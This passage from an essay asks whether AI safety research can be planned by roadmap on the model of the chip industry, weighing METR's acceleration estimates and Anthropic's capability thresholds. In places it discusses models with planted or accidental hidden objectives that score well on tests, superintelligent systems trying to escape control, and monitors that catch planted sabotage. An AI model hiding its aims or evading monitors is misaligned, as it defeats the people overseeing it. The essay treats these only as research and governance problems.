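Interpretability is much harder to put in a table. The 2026 Singapore Consensus states a clear main goal, which is to find out whether tools for looking inside a model have practical advantages over simpler methods. Chan and colleagues mention an exercise that could measure this, in which one team trains a hidden objective into a model and another team tries to find it. A roadmap could propose comparing the success of searchers who use internal tools with that of searchers who only question the model.

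| Requirement | Published baseline | 2028 | 2030 | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra share of hidden objectives found with internal tools | No agreed figure | 20 points* | 40 points* | Company interpretability teams* |

The numbers are unsupported. Without a baseline, a 20-point target might be trivial or impossible to meet. The planted objectives might also be easier to find than the ones people worry about, which arise by accident in ordinary training. Nobody can count the accidental objectives that a search misses, which is also a problem for Amodei's 2027 goal.

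The col
ours don't work either, because even a red cell assumes an agreed requirement. Experts still disagree about how much certainty interpretability has to provide, and they might not even choose the same scale for measuring it. The owner cell is easy to fill this time, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have teams that could accept a target immediately if someone could specify one.

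## Can AI safety research be planned by roadmap?

Research on security, evaluation and defences against known faults is narrow enough to plan by roadmap now, but the field as a whole lacks the shared measure of progress and the commercial pressure that kept the chip roadmap going. A roadmap can partly cope with the speed of AI progress by tying its steps to what AI systems can do instead of to dates. This requires people to agree on what the systems can do, which is getting harder.

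### The case for one plan

Supporters of a single plan worry that AI could still be unsafe even if every group succeeded at its own task. If researchers found a way to control even a superintelligent system that tried to escape, someone would still have to get every developer to use it. A safer training method might require a company to spend hundreds of millions of dollars rebuilding its infrastructure, and a treaty between the US and China would need some way to detect violations.

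One advocate made this case in a 2025 online post, after asking roughly 30 people at a conference what the overall plan for AI safety was and finding no consensus. The post compares some safety work to a beautifully carved door that a craftsman brings to a building site, only to find a pavilion with no walls.

The proposed plan has five parts. Four are problems to solve: misalignment, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents. The fifth is a way to enforce the solutions worldwide. Each part would break down into more detailed problems, so that any researcher could show where their work fits. Critics would be expected to offer a better alternative, and the central version of the plan would change once enough people agreed on one.

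The advocate also suggested a goal of cutting the risk of human extinction from AI to 1 in 14 million per century, with stages at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. The final figure comes from the odds of a fatal crash on an airline flight. Extinction risk can't be measured by counting past events, as crash risk can, so no test could show whether the field had reached 1 in 1,000 or was still at 1 in 100. The plan also has no dates or owners, and its author admits putting it together in a hurry.

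The post discusses several objections to a central plan. One is that a mistaken plan would mislead everybody at once. Another is that publishing the plan would help people get around it, so the post proposes keeping sensitive details private. For those who think it's too early for any plan, it suggests that the plan could be a wide search, perhaps for two years, after which people would compare results.

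Most of the commenters were sympathetic. One suggested that Google DeepMind's 2025 approach was already the best plan for alignment. Another found only one plan with a score above zero on a website where people post and vote on AI safety plans, and took this as evidence that the community is better at criticising plans than at replacing them. That would be a bad sign for a document that is supposed to improve by replacement.

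The argument about the missing piece is convincing. The Singapore contributors likewise concluded that companies could have prevented many incidents with methods they already had. But finding such a gap requires a complete list of what has to go right, and a few people could write that list without getting the whole field to follow a single plan.

### Agreeing on a measure

Safety researchers have no measure of progress comparable to the wire measurements that chip engineers could use. In McLean's interviews, the researchers disagreed even about which disaster they were trying to prevent.

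A company can choose its own definition of success, as Anthropic has done. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to repeat every year, has five headings, the first of which is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Another company could define "solved" very differently. Anthropic also assesses its own progress, although the report ends with comments from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board.

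Smaller goals are easier to check but may measure only activity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two goals on its safety roadmap by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were probably worth doing, but neither shows that a model became safer.

However, Moore's law was a less solid measure than people remember. Mollick (2006) found that the praise for it did not match its record. Companies used the law to make predictions, turned the predictions into production goals, and then treated the results as confirmation that the law was a good measure of progress. On this account, the law was accurate partly because the industry agreed to use it.

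Safety researchers could also agree on an imperfect metric, but they would have more trouble discovering its faults. If a chipmaker optimized for the wrong metric, customers would complain that their computers were slow or hot. A model with hidden aims could score well for years, and its users would have no reason to complain until it acted on those aims.

The objection therefore rules out a single way of scoring progress across the whole field, but it still allows narrower roadmaps. Security is a good candidate, because a company can hire experts to try to steal a dummy model and record how long it takes them. Evaluation is another, since researchers can plant a known flaw in a model and count how many tests detect it. Gekker and colleagues' 68 security projects would be a reasonable place to start. The main risk is that funders would prefer work with numerical measures, so they would need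 to set aside some money for theory and other work without them.

### Betting on the wrong approach

A common plan could also lead everyone to pursue the same approach and fail. This is a serious worry in a young field, and people who hold it doubt that one coherent plan is desirable when so much is uncertain.

Researchers can crowd into one approach even without a roadmap. Many worked on sparse coding in 2025, for example, though no roadmap had directed them to it. A published comparison of approaches might have led some of them to work on something else.

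A roadmap can also include several approaches, which can give a better chance of success than choosing one. In a hypothetical case, three approaches each have a 20% chance of working, and giving all the money to one would raise its chance to 30%. If they succeed or fail independently, funding all three gives a 49% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.8³).

Approaches often share assumptions, though. Suppose there's a 50% chance that models write down their real reasoning, and all three approaches fail if they don't. If they do, each approach independently has a 40% chance of working. Each one's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one works falls to 39% (0.5 × (1 − 0.6³)). Funders should therefore look for approaches that would fail for different reasons, and a plan that sets out each approach's assumptions makes this much easier.

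Politics may be a bigger danger to a roadmap than honest error. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, Gordon Moore and his associates set up the chip roadmaps to determine the direction and pace of innovation across the industry. Managing the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the business until the mid-2010s. An AI safety roadmap that relied on OpenAI or Anthropic for most of its experts could easily favour defences that suit those companies' models, and smaller developers would have to adopt them or explain why they hadn't. The roadmap could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by stating what a defence must achieve and leaving the method open.

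### Who gains from meeting a target

Intel had a good reason to promote a shared schedule. It couldn't keep up with Moore's law unless other companies developed new materials and machines in time. The suppliers gained too, because a tool that arrived on schedule had buyers.

A forecast can come true because people act on it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that the law wasn't inevitable, and that a simple observation about a young industry became an expectation that engineers worked to fulfil. But expectation alone wasn't enough. The same industry expected 450 mm wafers and much faster clocks, and got neither because it lacked the money or hit physical limits.

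Safety targets are more likely to work this way when a failure costs the developer money. A business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes employees' files, so AI companies have a commercial reason to reduce that kind of accident. But if someone uses a model to help make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who aren't the developer's customers. Companies therefore have the least commercial reason to prevent the rare, enormous harms that most worry safety researchers.

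A public goal can still help inside a company. Anthropic hopes its roadmap will act as a "forcing function", since many of the goals require different departments to work together. An engineer who needs help from another team can point to the published date. This is useful as long as the company's leaders want the goal met. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power when the company's leaders had other uses for it.

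Somebody else has to give companies an incentive to prevent harms to outsiders. A government could require a defence in the AI systems it buys, or fund the research directly, as the UK does. A regulator could fine companies that miss a standard. Each of these would do more than a better-written target, so this objection is the strongest of the five against any roadmap that companies write alone.

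The self-fulfilling effect could backfire. To set safety deadlines, planners must estimate when dangerous abilities will arrive. If a respected international body published a table that put automated AI research in 2027, a company that had planned it for 2028 might decide it was behind. Chip planners wanted their forecasts to speed up the industry, but many safety researchers want to slow AI development, so they should be careful about publishing a timetable for capabilities.

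### What rivals can share

AI companies guard their results closely. Between August and October 2026, the independent testing organisation METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but kept the right to remove private information from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers.

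Secrecy need not prevent a shared plan. Chip firms also kept secrets from one another, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* suggests that this was why they needed a roadmap. Intel left much of its early long-range research to companies such as IBM and RCA, and chipmakers later passed such work to equipment vendors, universities and others. These organisations needed a common target because they depended on one another but couldn't see all of each other's work.

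The comparison with chipmaking is limited because rival AI companies need one another less and are likely to disclose less. A chipmaker couldn't make anything if its supplier was late, but Anthropic can release a model even if OpenAI's safety research is behind schedule.

METR's study suggests a workable compromise. METR staff saw confidential data, took no payment from Anthropic, and published their main conclusions with a list of the important evidence they couldn't discuss. An outside group could track progress on safety in the same way. For example, it could report that two of five companies had met a target for catching sabotage, without publishing how. Readers would have to trust the group's judgement, which is not ideal but is better than relying on each company's own account.

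Competition law is a smaller obstacle than people sometimes think. A 1984 US law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition, and it lowers the damages partners face if they notify the government and later lose a case. Companies that build a shared test should be fairly safe, but agreeing to hold back their models until all of them have passed it is riskier because it restricts what customers can buy. They would probably want a government's explicit permission before making such an agreement.

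The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already does some of the safer kind of cooperation. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It could maintain a roadmap for jailbreak tests or model security, much as the chip companies' associations did for manufacturing. But it doesn't represent the big Chinese developers, which aren't members. For rival states, the realistic place to start is a subject where an accident would hurt both sides, such as keeping weapons instructions out of training data.

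### When a year is too long

METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

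*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

These figures allow a rough comparison with a document that comes out once a year.

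| Pace compared with before | Earlier-pace progress between yearly editions | Gap between editions that would offset the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 13 months | 11 months |
| 1.4 times | 17 months | 9 months |
| 1.9 times | 23 months | 6 months |
| 2.9 times | 35 months | 4 months |

The two editions of the Singapore Consensus came out fourteen months apart. By METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models improved at the old pace for the first five of those months and 1.9 times as fast for the other nine, which adds up to about 22 months of progress at the old pace.

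This is awkward for a report that a hundred people have to approve, but planning is still possible. Chip planners corrected their tables between full editions, and a single organisation can make revisions much faster. Three new versions of Anthropic's safety policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A large group could meet once a year to agree on the problems, and a small committee could update the numbers every few months.

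The change of pace does more damage to the deadlines. If planners expect a dangerous ability in 24 months and know that a defence will take 18, they appear to have six months to spare. But if AI improves at 1.9 times the expected rate, the ability arrives in under 13 months, and the defence is more than five months late. Frequent revisions would reveal the problem, but the defence would still take 18 months to build unless AI also sped up the safety research.

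Some needs may change more slowly. METR measured tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar acceleration across several measures since 2024 but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. So a roadmap for software security would probably go out of date sooner than one for studying how people come to depend on chatbots.

Long planning horizons look hardest to defend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI drives its own development, less than a year away. If that's right, an industrial roadmap's usual span of ten to fifteen years would be useless. It might well be wrong, but a planner who can't rule it out has good reason not to schedule the most urgent work for 2030.

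### Triggers instead of dates

The usual answer is to set deadlines by AI's capabilities instead of by date. A plan might require a defence to be ready before AI can do a certain dangerous thing. This suits a field that forecasts badly. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. A capability deadline would still have worked after those forecasts failed, provided somebody noticed that AI had reached it.

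Anthropic already has a trigger of this kind. Its safety policy includes a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic has committed to pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap once that threshold is reached, whatever its competitors do.

In November 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether it had reached the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two of the company's documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold, but wasn't certain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be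 true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

METR, an outside organization, had already raised the question of timing. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. At the pace METR estimates, each month spent arguing about a threshold allows nearly as much AI progress as two months did at the earlier rate.

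Measurements of AI capabilities are also becoming less reliable as models improve. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a plan required a defence by the time models could do 40 hours of work, the test couldn't reliably show when they had reached that point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

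Planners can allow for much of this. They can set the trigger well below the dangerous level, so that there's time to finish the defence. They can name an outside body to decide when a company has reached it. They can also agree in advance on what happens if the measurement fails. Here is an invented example:

> Before any model reaches a time horizon of 12 hours, its developer will show that its monitors catch 95% of planted sabotage. Institute A will measure the time horizon and the catch rate. If it can't measure the time horizon reliably, the developer will treat the model as having reached 12 hours.

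The last sentence matters most because it gives the developer a reason to help build a better test. Without it, a company could continue for as long as the evidence remained unclear. The entry is also stricter than Anthropic's promise to "pursue" its goals, because a company could keep that promise without achieving any of them.
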